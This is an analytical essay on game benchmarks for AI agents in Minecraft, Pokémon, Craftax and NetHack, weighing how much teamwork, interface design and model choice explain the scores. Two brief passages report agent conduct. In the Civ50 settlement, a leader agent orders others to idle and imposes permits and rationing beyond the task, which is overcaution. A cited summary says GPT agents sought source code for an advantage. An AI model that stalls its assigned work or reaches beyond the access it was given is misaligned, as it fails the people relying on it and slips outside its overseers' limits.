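The tools make demolition easy. An agent in the printed construction transcript carries a diamond pickaxe, which breaks a stone block in about a third of a second, whereas placing a block with ready-made commands takes two model calls. Mineflayer's pathfinder can also dig through blocks in a character's way, so an agent could damage a wall by walking to the other side. That would leave a hole but wouldn't explain a whole missing layer.

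!checkBlueprintLevel doesn't show who placed a block or where a teammate is working. After an agent demolishes a layer, the next agent to check sees only that the stone is missing. It may rebuild the layer without learning that someone removed it, and the cycle can repeat.

A harness could prevent much of this without the agents having to talk to each other. It already compares the building with the blueprint to compute the score, so it could stop agents from removing correctly placed blocks. It could also give each agent its own half of the site. Both changes would help the team finish, but they would also remove some of the coordination the benchmark is meant to test.

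### Is communication the main bottleneck?

White and colleagues conclude that communication is the main bottleneck in agents' teamwork. Their main evidence is that scores dropped when agents had to explain detailed plans to each other. They put the drop at "as much as 15%" in their abstract and at over 15% elsewhere in the paper. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, a later version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gives the drop as "up to" 15%.

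Their detailed results contradict their claim that hiding plans lowered every model's score in both cooking and crafting. In cooking, GPT-4o's score rose from 58% with all recipes available to 83% with recipes hidden from both agents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 92% to 67%. In crafting, Llama 3.3 70B scored 36% with or without the full plan.

The percentages look more dramatic than they are because so few runs lie behind them. All the cooking figures fit 12 runs with no recipes hidden, 12 with one agent blocked and six with both blocked. The crafting results cover 14 tasks with the full plan and 11 with a partial one. Converted back into successes, they look like this:

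| | Runs per model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, no recipes hidden | 12 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 67% |
| Cooking, one agent blocked | 12 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 61% |
| Cooking, both agents blocked | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 61% |
| Crafting, full plan | 14 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 52% |
| Crafting, partial plan | 11 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 45% |

Claude's drop from 92% to 67% reflects one failure in 12 runs with recipes visible and two in six with them hidden. If hiding the recipes made no difference, two or more of the three failures would fall among those six runs about a quarter of the time by chance. GPT-4o's rise could just as easily be chance. Together, the three models' success rate fell by six or seven points when recipes or plans were hidden. White and colleagues expected a fall, but this one is too small to be conclusive with so few runs.

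Hiding a recipe may also be a poor way to force agents to talk. GPT-4o may have made bread from memory without asking anyone. The interface also reveals recipes, because the reply to a failed !craftRecipe lists the ingredients. Unless the researchers changed this reply for the blocked tasks, one failed attempt would have shown Andy that a compass takes four ingots.

The small Llama model that White and colleagues trained on successful runs fits this explanation. A small model probably remembers fewer recipes, and this one went from five successes in 12 cooking runs to none in six when both agents were blocked. But the drop could also be due to chance, or the small model could be worse at asking.

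Complex buildings lowered some models' scores by similar amounts:

| Construction score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest complexity of materials | 37% | 37% | 21% |
| Highest complexity of materials | 27% | 38% | 14% |
| Lowest complexity of rooms | 36% | 39% | 22% |
| Highest complexity of rooms | 27% | 39% | 13% |

GPT-4o lost about ten points on the more complex buildings and eight with partial crafting plans. Agents also have more to discuss when a building needs many materials, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of planning and communication. Still, the results don't support ranking communication as the main difficulty.

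The agents completed no crafting tasks in the earlier test without communication, so they need to talk, but that test can't show whether talking more skilfully would help.

The drop in performance from two agents to five is better evidence of a coordination problem, but it doesn't show whether the models or the conversation rules caused it. MINDcraft lets an agent talk to only one other agent at a time, which doesn't affect a team of two but slows down a team of five. Every increase in team size therefore also made the interface more restrictive, and no experiment in the paper varied the conversation rules.

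Running the five-agent tasks again with the same model and a group chat would separate the two. Another useful test would show every agent its teammates' inventories and recipes. The gain would directly measure how much a team loses because its members have to ask for this information.

### TeamCraft: watching instead of talking

Agents can also coordinate by looking at what their teammates are doing. *TeamCraft* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a Minecraft benchmark in which each agent receives a first-person image and a list of its inventory. The instructions include three drawings of the task, from above, the front and the left. Agents act through eight kinds of high-level command, such as obtaining a block or farming a crop.

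The tasks are building, clearing an area, farming and smelting. In a building task, one agent may have to wait for another to place the block that will support its own. Farming tasks have more farmland than the team needs, so an agent should stop sowing once its teammates' fields will supply enough.

As in TickingCollab, either one central model controls the whole team or each agent chooses its own actions. In the second case, an agent has only its own view and information about what its teammates were carrying at the start, and it gets no messages from them.

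To produce examples for training, Long and colleagues wrote a planner that has access to hidden information about the world. It assigns actions so as to minimise a cost:

C = w₁T + w₂ΣEᵢ + w₃D + w₄ΣΣcᵢⱼ + w₅U

T is the total time, Eᵢ counts the idle actions of agent i, D covers actions that depend on one another, cᵢⱼ is the cost of having agent i carry out action j, and U counts redundant actions. The weights w determine how much each term matters. This formula measures teamwork in more detail than MineCollab's scores do. If two agents both cook the rabbit stew, U increases, but their MineCollab score doesn't drop as long as the meal is ready in time.

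The planner supplied one example for each of about 55,000 task variants, but models still had serious trouble with goals, scenes and team sizes that were missing from training. The training examples had two or three agents, and some of the tests had four. The agents don't send messages, so slow or badly addressed ones can't explain the trouble with a fourth agent. The lack of four-agent teams in training may be enough to explain it, and models from 2024 also read images less well than current ones.

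### PillagerBench: two against two

Opponents make a shared plan harder to stick to because they can change the world it was based on. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in two-minute Minecraft matches between teams of two. The agents write JavaScript, much as Voyager did, and can send signals to each other from their programs.

In the first of its two games, Mushroom War, each team has 12 mushroom blocks to harvest and 12 slime blocks that get in the way. Mushrooms grow back only while seven or fewer slime blocks remain, so a team has to remove at least five and keep removing them as they return. It makes sense for one agent to clear slime while the other harvests. If both go for the same block, one wastes its time. Some of the built-in opponents, which follow fixed scripts, also place slime in the other team's area or destroy its mushrooms.

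The second game, Dash & Dine, is about cooking. Only three kinds of food count for each team, and more nourishing dishes earn more points. A team may plan to bake potatoes and then find that its opponents have replaced the potato plants with berry bushes.

A two-minute match leaves agents little time to negotiate. Yi and colleagues measured 20 seconds per model call in their Minecraft tests, and at that speed an agent could make only six calls in a row during a match. Schipper and colleagues' system, TactiCrafter, therefore writes a plan before each match, in at most six short lines, that assigns jobs to agents by name. Between matches, it revises the plan using the previous match's events and a guess at the opponents' tactics.

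TactiCrafter gives its agents an agreed plan, a record of how items depend on each other and a model of their opponents. These agents did better than agents that acted at random and agents that reasoned step by step without these additions. Because they had all three, the result doesn't show how much the shared plan helped on its own.

### Fifty agents in one settlement

All these teams are small. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes Civ50, an experiment that put 50 agents in one Minecraft world. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, ran it with Olam Labs, a company that builds environments for groups of agents. The agents all used GPT-6.1 Sol and had three hours to "Build a thriving civilization."

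The agents acted through tools and scripts based on Mineflayer. To work together, they could look up any of the 50 agents in a directory, message each other directly, and read and write files on a shared computer.

Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. They also began asking Ada, the first agent in the directory, to approve what they were doing, and Ada became their leader. A random choice of leader would have had a one in 50 chance of picking the first name, so the order of the list probably mattered. Giving each agent the directory in a different order would test this, and might produce several rival leaders.

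Ada wrote a plan in a shared file, with the coordinates of chests, wheat plants and a lit shelter, the names of injured agents and a request to stop building new storage. One edit to a file like this can inform 49 agents. Requests for approval are slower. If each of the other agents asked one question and each answer took 20 seconds, Ada would need more than 16 minutes, most of a 20-minute Minecraft day.

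The first night made the agents more cautious. They died 22 times in the first 20 minutes and 12 times in the remaining two hours and 40 minutes. On the first night, Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while lighting a quarry, made fertiliser from the skeleton's bone and took it to the farm, where a spider killed her character. On later nights, the agents crowded into shelters and avoided risky work. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until they had an assignment.

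This caution made little sense in the game, because a dead character came back and lost only what it was carrying. Under Minecraft's normal rules it also comes back with full health and no hunger, so a starving agent could have stored its belongings in a chest and died to get rid of its hunger. The Gemini agents that beat the Ender Dragon did use death as a quick way home.

Food became the main concern. An agent named Ines kept a ration ledger in a shared file and approved withdrawals one by one. In one message, Ines allowed Lorcan one cooked cod from a particular chest and told Lorcan to eat it, confirm that its hunger had improved and avoid optional mining afterwards. The agents also introduced written rules, permits and appointed operators. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, four agents spent 11 minutes deciding which single agent should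 fertilise a wheat field.

Some of the paperwork dealt with real weaknesses in the interface. In the rules for food distribution, Ada warned that the tool's report of who had picked up an item was not enough, so Ines had to confirm that the recipient had the food and had eaten it before recording it as served. Ada also banned throwing food in a crowd, presumably because the wrong agent might pick it up, and had agents take reserved portions from a chest instead. MINDcraft's !givePlayer command handles part of this problem in code by checking who receives the item.

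One version of the ledger carries the note "Reported values, not live", so Ines could have been rationing food by out-of-date figures. A query that returned every agent's current hunger would have replaced many messages and much of the ledger.

快科技 calls the experiment a failure. Y Combinator describes a settlement that turned from growth to survival. Nobody defined "thriving" in advance, so the run has no score to compare with others. Keeping 49 others fed from a few fields could reasonably count as an achievement for an agent. Fifty characters can strip the nearest trees in a minute and a half, which creates shortages that a team of four would not face.

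### Thirty-nine messages an hour, or two

The Civ50 agents sent about 5,900 messages. Per agent and hour, this comes to

5,900 / (50 × 3) ≈ 39

For the four Gemini agents of Faldor and colleagues, who sent 229 messages in 27 hours and 14 minutes, it is

229 / (4 × 27.2) ≈ 2

The two runs differ in model, harness, number of agents, length and goal, so comparing them doesn't show that the quieter team won because it talked less. Killing a dragon is a definite goal with known steps, whereas 50 agents trying to build a thriving civilisation have to agree on what that means before they can divide up the work.

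Each line of the Gemini team's chat also reached three teammates, so counting messages received is fairer than counting messages sent. If every Civ50 message went to one agent, agents received about 39 messages per agent-hour in Civ50 and six in the Gemini run, which reduces the gap from a factor of 19 to a factor of six. Both teams also used shared notes, which neither count includes.

Frequent messaging can be a result of a settlement's problems as well as a cause. Hungry agents write to ask for food, so a settlement with a food shortage will have more messages even if its agents communicate efficiently. And with only one run on each side, we can't tell how much either rate would vary between runs.

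Comparing death rates is equally misleading. The Gemini agents died about 5.6 times per agent-hour and the Civ50 agents 0.2 times, but this doesn't mean that dying more often helps agents succeed. A useful experiment would keep the model, world and goal fixed and limit how many messages each agent may send.

### GPT against Claude

According to 快科技, Y Combinator and Olam Labs also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team tries to destroy the other's bed. Players can respawn only while their team's bed is standing. The GPT team attacked more and used more complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

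A fault in a tool then stopped agents from breaking blocks. GPT agents found the cause and shared a workaround with their team, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks could not be broken and gave up. In Bed Wars, teams usually surround their bed with blocks, so an agent that can't break them can hardly attack. The broken tool could explain part of the Claude team's defensive style. The GPT team still had a real advantage in this match, because all its agents could use what one of them discovered.

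In Mindustry, a strategy game about building factories and defending them, each side had 50 agents, and GPT won six of seven matches. If the teams were equally good, GPT would win at least six of seven about 6% of the time, so the GPT agents were probably better at this game with this harness.

The researchers describe the GPT agents as a swarm that split work into small tasks and exchanged messages constantly. The Claude agents acted more as if they had a single leader and reached agreement more democratically. The researchers think the swarm style suits a game that demands quick reactions. But the two groups differed in model as well as style, so GPT may have won because its agents planned better or made fewer errors with the tools.

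Agents messaged each other often in a Mindustry game they won and in a Civ50 settlement that struggled. In Civ50, GPT agents also deferred to a leader. The game and the way agents communicate may therefore influence a team's style as much as the model does.

ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), an AI-written summary of a ZDNet article, adds that GPT agents looked for source code that could give them an advantage and that Claude agents did not. If so, some of GPT's success could come from information that the Claude agents never looked for. The researchers have released their agents and environments, and they suggest that the next experiments mix models within a team and vary team size.

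## How much of the result comes from the interface

A faulty tool held back the Claude team more than the GPT team in Bed Wars, and nobody knows how the match would have gone with a working one.

Every game score belongs to a model and a harness together. Creus Castanyer and colleagues build this into their notation, in which an agent's policy depends on both:

π(a | h; θ, η)

The agent's expected score is J(θ; η), where θ is the model's parameters and η is the harness. The model has no score J(θ) on its own, because it can't play without a harness.

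Researchers who test one model with different harnesses can measure how much the harness changes that model's results. If they test different models with one harness, they can compare the models, but the comparison applies only to that harness. They have to vary both to find out whether a harness helps some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction.

### An invented example

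Suppose researchers test two models on the same Minecraft tasks, once with ready-made commands and once with programs that the model writes itself. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented success rates | Ready-made commands | Own programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% |

A laboratory that tests only commands will report that A is ten points better. One that tests only programs will report that B is 40 points better. Model B might be a good programmer that often picks the wrong command from a long list. The interaction is the difference between what B and A gain from programs:

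(80 − 50) − (40 − 60) = 50 points

Now suppose a developer switches from model A to model B and from commands to programs at the same time, and success rises from 60% to 80%. Changing only the model would have lowered success to 50%, and changing only the interface would have lowered it to 40%. The model's share of the 20-point gain is therefore −10 points if the model changes first and +40 if it changes second. Averaging the two orders attributes 15 points to the model and 5 to the interface, even though either change alone would have made the agent worse.

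The post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a case in which both the model and the harness changed. Its author had spent four months improving a harness for a game in which the player must carry three keys to one room and open three locks. The harness gave the agent a map to update, a record of causes and effects, and a step before each action to choose the best test of its current hypotheses. No model finished the game until the author adjusted the harness one evening and Opus 5 won by the next morning. To separate the effects of the two changes, the author could run Opus 5 with the old harness and an older model with the new one.

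Measuring an interaction also takes more runs than comparing two scores. With n independent runs in each cell and success rates near 50%, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is about

0.71 / √n

for the difference between two cells and

1 / √n

for the interaction. For the same precision, an interaction therefore needs twice as many runs in each cell. With 25 runs per cell its standard error is 20 percentage points, and with five it is 45.

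### Two harnesses for Craftax

Guo and colleagues trace the case for studying interfaces to SWE-agent (2024), a system that repairs software. Its developers substantially raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, by redesigning the model's interface to the computer without changing the model.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made a similar comparison in Craftax, the survival game with nine floors. Both of their harnesses showed the game as a grid of symbols and let the model choose one move at a time, but they differed in much else:

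| | Basic | Guided Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and the main rules | A longer guide, with advice for the current floor |
| History | The conversation so far | The last eight actions and rewards |
| Notes | None | A scratchpad in six sections and a list of landmarks |
| Exploration | Whatever the earlier observations show | A summary of squares seen and places still to explore |
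| Extra model calls | None | Every five steps and after important events |

They ran five episodes per condition. With the models' reasoning set to "high", Guided Memory improved the average score of GPT-5.6 Terra and slightly improved that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Luna averaged more with Basic. The harness mattered more to Sol when it had more room to reason:

| GPT-5.6 Sol, share of maximum reward | High effort | Maximum effort |
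|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 11% | about 11% |
| Guided Memory | 11.4% | 15.8% |

Guided Memory barely helped Sol at high effort but added almost five points at maximum effort, possibly because Sol could then make better use of its notes. Testing only at high effort would have missed this gain.

The gain may not come from memory. The guide recommends, for instance, leaving the first floor once the agent has a stone pickaxe, a stone sword, four spare pieces of wood and enough food, drink and energy. People wrote this strategy, and a harness with the advice but no scratchpad might have done just as well. The extra calls also give the model more computation for each move.

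Changing the model made a bigger difference in points. In a single episode with Guided Memory at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% of the maximum reward, compared with Sol's average of 15.8%. That is a gain of nearly 36 points, or slightly more than a threefold increase. Sol's score had risen from 0.3% to 11.4% when a grid replaced Craftax's original list of coordinates, which is a gain of 11 points but a 38-fold increase. Whether the model or the interface mattered more therefore depends partly on whether the gains are measured in points or multiples. Testing Astra with the list of coordinates would show whether a stronger model can do without the grid.

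The larger of two Qwen models also did much better through an identical interface. On 303 shorter games, with 25 episodes of each, Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.5-4B in 270. It needed an average of 24 turns per episode, compared with 73 for the smaller model, and about 600,000 tokens compared with 2.15 million. High turn and token counts can therefore result from a weak model's aimless moves rather than from the interface.

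### Modules that help some models

Park and colleagues made the parts of a harness interchangeable. Each of their 12 games runs as a separate server, and so does a package of modules for tasks such as reflection and planning. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to language models, so a researcher can combine any game, model and series of modules in one script.

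In Super Mario, for example, the reflection module receives the game state before and after the last action and outputs a critique of that action. In one printed example, Mario stands at the same coordinates both times, in front of the same bricks, so the action evidently achieved nothing. The action module then receives the critique and the current state, and outputs a jump level from 0 to 6.

People can submit a new model or a new series of modules to the benchmark's leaderboard. New models run with the default modules, and a new series of modules must keep the same structure in every game.

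Across 15 models, the commercial ones benefited from longer series of modules, while the open-source ones gained little, possibly because each module's output becomes part of the next one's input. When Mario is stuck, a capable model may identify the cause, but a weak one may misidentify it and then act on the mistake. The commercial models also scored higher overall, so the difference may come from ability rather than from whether a model is open. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current open ones may benefit more.

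This interaction affects any ranking made with a single harness. A benchmark that always uses a long series of modules will show a larger gap between commercial and open models than one that prompts the model for a move directly.

### Making Pokémon results comparable

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and Claude used 35,000 actions to complete a small section of a Pokémon game. Karten and colleagues point out that such results can't be compared, because the games, harnesses and measures all differed.

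The PokéAgent Challenge sets everyone the same task, beating the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. It describes each system by how the system represents the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gives and any fine-tuning, although fine-tuning changes the model and not the harness. These descriptions show how two systems differ but don't remove the differences, so the paper also tests five models in one harness. That harness combines a pathfinding tool, button presses and a way to look up game knowledge with separate sub-agents for battles, puzzles, reflection and checking objectives.

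| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, winner of the competition | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the shared harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the shared harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

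Claude's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same model and harness. Comparing the models on a single run each could therefore have been very misleading.

Measuring by time also favours quick models, because the game keeps running while they think. Gemini 3 Flash finished first but used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. In the competition, the team Deepest came fifth by time but needed the fewest steps, 649 compared with 1,608 for Heatz. Heatz used a language model to divide up the task and write scripts, then trained small, fast neural networks on them.

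Karten and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three harnesses made for programming. Models that succeeded in the Pokémon harness struggled in these, losing track of their progress and making false assumptions about it. The researchers concluded that long games seem to need a very different harness design from coding sessions.

Seven months later, four Gemini players using a general coding agent killed the Ender Dragon. Faldor and colleagues gave the agent a persistent memory and told it to save whatever had to survive context compaction, a setup similar to the long-term memory that Karten and colleagues had recommended. But the Gemini players also used a newer model and received exact coordinates from Mineflayer, while the Pokémon agents had to work mostly from images. Any of these differences could explain why a coding harness did so much better in October than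 in March.

### Code or tool calls, and a smaller toolbox

Experiments outside games can compare interfaces without having to account for monsters and random landscapes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone assistant with 511 tools in 16 kinds of app. In a typical task, a user might send a photograph of a poster and ask the agent to add the event to a calendar. A program checks the final state of the simulated phone in each of the 258 scenarios.

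An agent can either write Python code in which the tools are ordinary functions or make structured calls that must match a schema. A model that writes reliable Python should gain more from the first mode than one whose programs often break. Because agents restricted to structured calls can still run code through one of the tools, comparing the two modes will probably understate the difference between using a list of commands and programming freely.

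The 511 tools are too many to describe in one prompt, so the agent searches for tools by describing what it needs. The harness adds the matches to the agent's current list and drops tools the agent hasn't used for a while. A badly worded search can therefore lead to failure. Ma and colleagues also prepared smaller toolboxes with 276, 165 and 30 tools, which let researchers measure how much of the difficulty comes from the number of tools. MINDcraft's 47 commands are closest in number to the smallest toolbox, and its harness can describe them all in every prompt.

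Even the best of the 12 models tested completed fewer than half of the scenarios. In 53% of failures, the agent followed the right steps but had misread an image. Small models more often failed by choosing the wrong steps, and large ones by misreading images. An improvement to the interface may therefore help only some models. A shorter list of tools should most help a model that picks the wrong ones, while a written description of each image should most help a model that plans well but misreads numbers.

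Agents also scored roughly 20 points lower when they received all the images at the start than when the images arrived during the conversation. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that a Minecraft agent might also do better if its harness showed each part of a blueprint only when the agent needed it.

### Three ways to kill a dragon

The three projects that killed the Ender Dragon in 2026 used very different interfaces, as Faldor and colleagues describe them:

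| | Player | Interface | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | One Claude Opus 5 agent | 37 high-level Minecraft tools | Normal |
| Second project | A planner paired with another model | The second model selects each action | Peaceful |
| Third project | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Their own programs, with plain Mineflayer and its pathfinder | Easy |

The second project is called "Astra and JEV Minecraft agent", so its planner is probably GPT-6 Astra and the model that selects actions is probably Jev. Jev also appeared in Yu and colleagues' experiments on loops.

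The three projects used different models and faced different levels of danger. The Claude agent played on Normal difficulty and had the hardest fights. It also had no teammate to collect its belongings after a death, whereas bulicame recovered the Gemini team's twelve Eyes of Ender.

On Peaceful, Blazes and Endermen do not appear, so a player can't make Eyes of Ender in the usual way. The second project's agent played in a fixed world that speedrunners use, which may have solved this problem. Each frame of an End portal has a small chance of already containing an eye, and players know of worlds in which all twelve do. In such a world, the agent could skip several of the hardest steps if it knew or could find the portal's location. The Gemini team had a random world and had to search for its stronghold.

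The number of attempts each success took also matters. The Gemini team won on its first launch, but if either of the other projects needed many attempts, its agent is less reliable than its one success suggests.

The Gemini run shows that a strong model can finish the game with no hand-built tools beyond Mineflayer and its pathfinder. Further tools may still be useful, since nobody has tested whether the same Gemini agents would win faster with the 37 tools.

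A proper comparison could run Gemini and Claude alone, each with the 37 tools and with plain Mineflayer, in the same random worlds and on the same difficulty. Ten runs of each of the four combinations would cost about $20,800 if each run cost as much as the Gemini team's $520. Ten wins or losses per combination would still give only a very rough estimate of how much the interface's effect depends on the model. Recording when the agent completes each of the thirteen steps towards the dragon would provide much more information about every run, including runs where the agent never reaches the End.

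### An agent that built its own harness

Kenny, whose blog reported the 2026 NetHack win, spent part of January testing models in a handmade harness. At the time, Kenny believed an agent would win only if a person carefully designed the right interface and context for it. In September, GPT-6 Astra won with a harness it had written itself. Kenny contributed no code and did not read Astra's.

Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the game's sturdier characters, on a public server. It came close to winning on its first attempt and succeeded on its third, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny outlines an interface with four main parts:

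- Astra read the game as terminal text with some added structure.
- It could send several key presses together, with safeguards against blindly holding down a key.
- Helper code dealt with the tedious parts of play.
- Files stored what the agent needed to remember, in place of one enormous conversation.

The run was also "open book", and Astra could consult material that included source code. An agent that knows the exact rules for a monster has an advantage over most human players, who learn those rules from their characters' deaths.

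Each part of this list has a counterpart in harnesses that people designed for other games. Astra didn't do without an interface. It took over the work of designing one, as the Gemini agents did when they wrote 42 helper functions during their run. In terms of the notation, the harness then depends on the model, and the score becomes

J(θ; η(θ))

This kind of test measures both how well a model builds tools and how well it plays. Running an older model in Astra's finished harness would separate the two abilities. If the older model also came close to winning, good tools would explain much of the improvement since January.

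### Do stronger models still need hand-built tools?

The dragon and NetHack wins support the view that better models make hand-built tools unnecessary. So does the Pokémon FireRed result reported in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 finished the game with a "minimal, vision-only harness". In March, Karten and colleagues still described a harness with perception, memory and planning modules as necessary for any progress in Pokémon Emerald.

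Guo and colleagues describe a wider trend of developers training the models themselves to plan, use tools and recover from errors. A harness's reminder to check the inventory becomes unnecessary once the model does so without it. The reminder may even hinder the agent, as ToolPulse's reminders did in one pilot task.

But interfaces still change the scores of the strongest models. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced the original text format of MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack, Astra's score rose from 65% to 85%. This was the largest increase among the 20 model-game pairs they compared, even though the original format already included a map drawn in text characters.

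ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve completely, is another example. Strands Agents scored 99.95% on it without screenshots, using a general-purpose harness that developers also use for ordinary products. Fable 5 did not complete every puzzle in Anthropic's test, which did not allow a harness of this kind. The improvement can be attributed to the harness only to the extent that the models behind the two results are equally capable.

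A simple formula can account for much of this mixed evidence. Let m be a model's ability at a task and k the help it gets from the interface, and suppose that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + k))

If better tools raise k by 1, a success rate of 50% rises to 73%, but a rate of 95% rises only to 98%, and one of 2% only to 5%. The same tools would seem to help less as models master a game, then help more again when researchers move to a harder one. For current models, killing the dragon on Normal is probably a good test of an interface, but crafting a bookshelf may no longer be.

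The formula gives every model the same k, so it doesn't allow for cases like the invented table, where which model does better depends on the interface. Luna averaged higher with the Basic harness than with Guided Memory, while Guided Memory helped the two other models. That doesn't fit the formula either, though five episodes per condition are too few to be sure.

Whether a model can replace a tool also depends on the kind of tool. An agent that can write and save programs can make its own crafting function, route planner or item counter. For such an agent, hand-built versions mainly save time, sometimes a lot of it. The Gemini agents needed more than four and a half hours to destroy the dragon's ten crystals, and a well-tested function might have been much faster.

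Programming skill can't give an agent information or actions that its harness doesn't provide. Both harnesses in the Craftax experiment forbid scripts and accept one move per turn, so even an agent that programs very well has to cross the map one square at a time. In Park and colleagues' version of Super Mario, Mario always runs to the right and the model decides only how high he jumps, so even a better model couldn't make him stop and wait for an enemy to pass.
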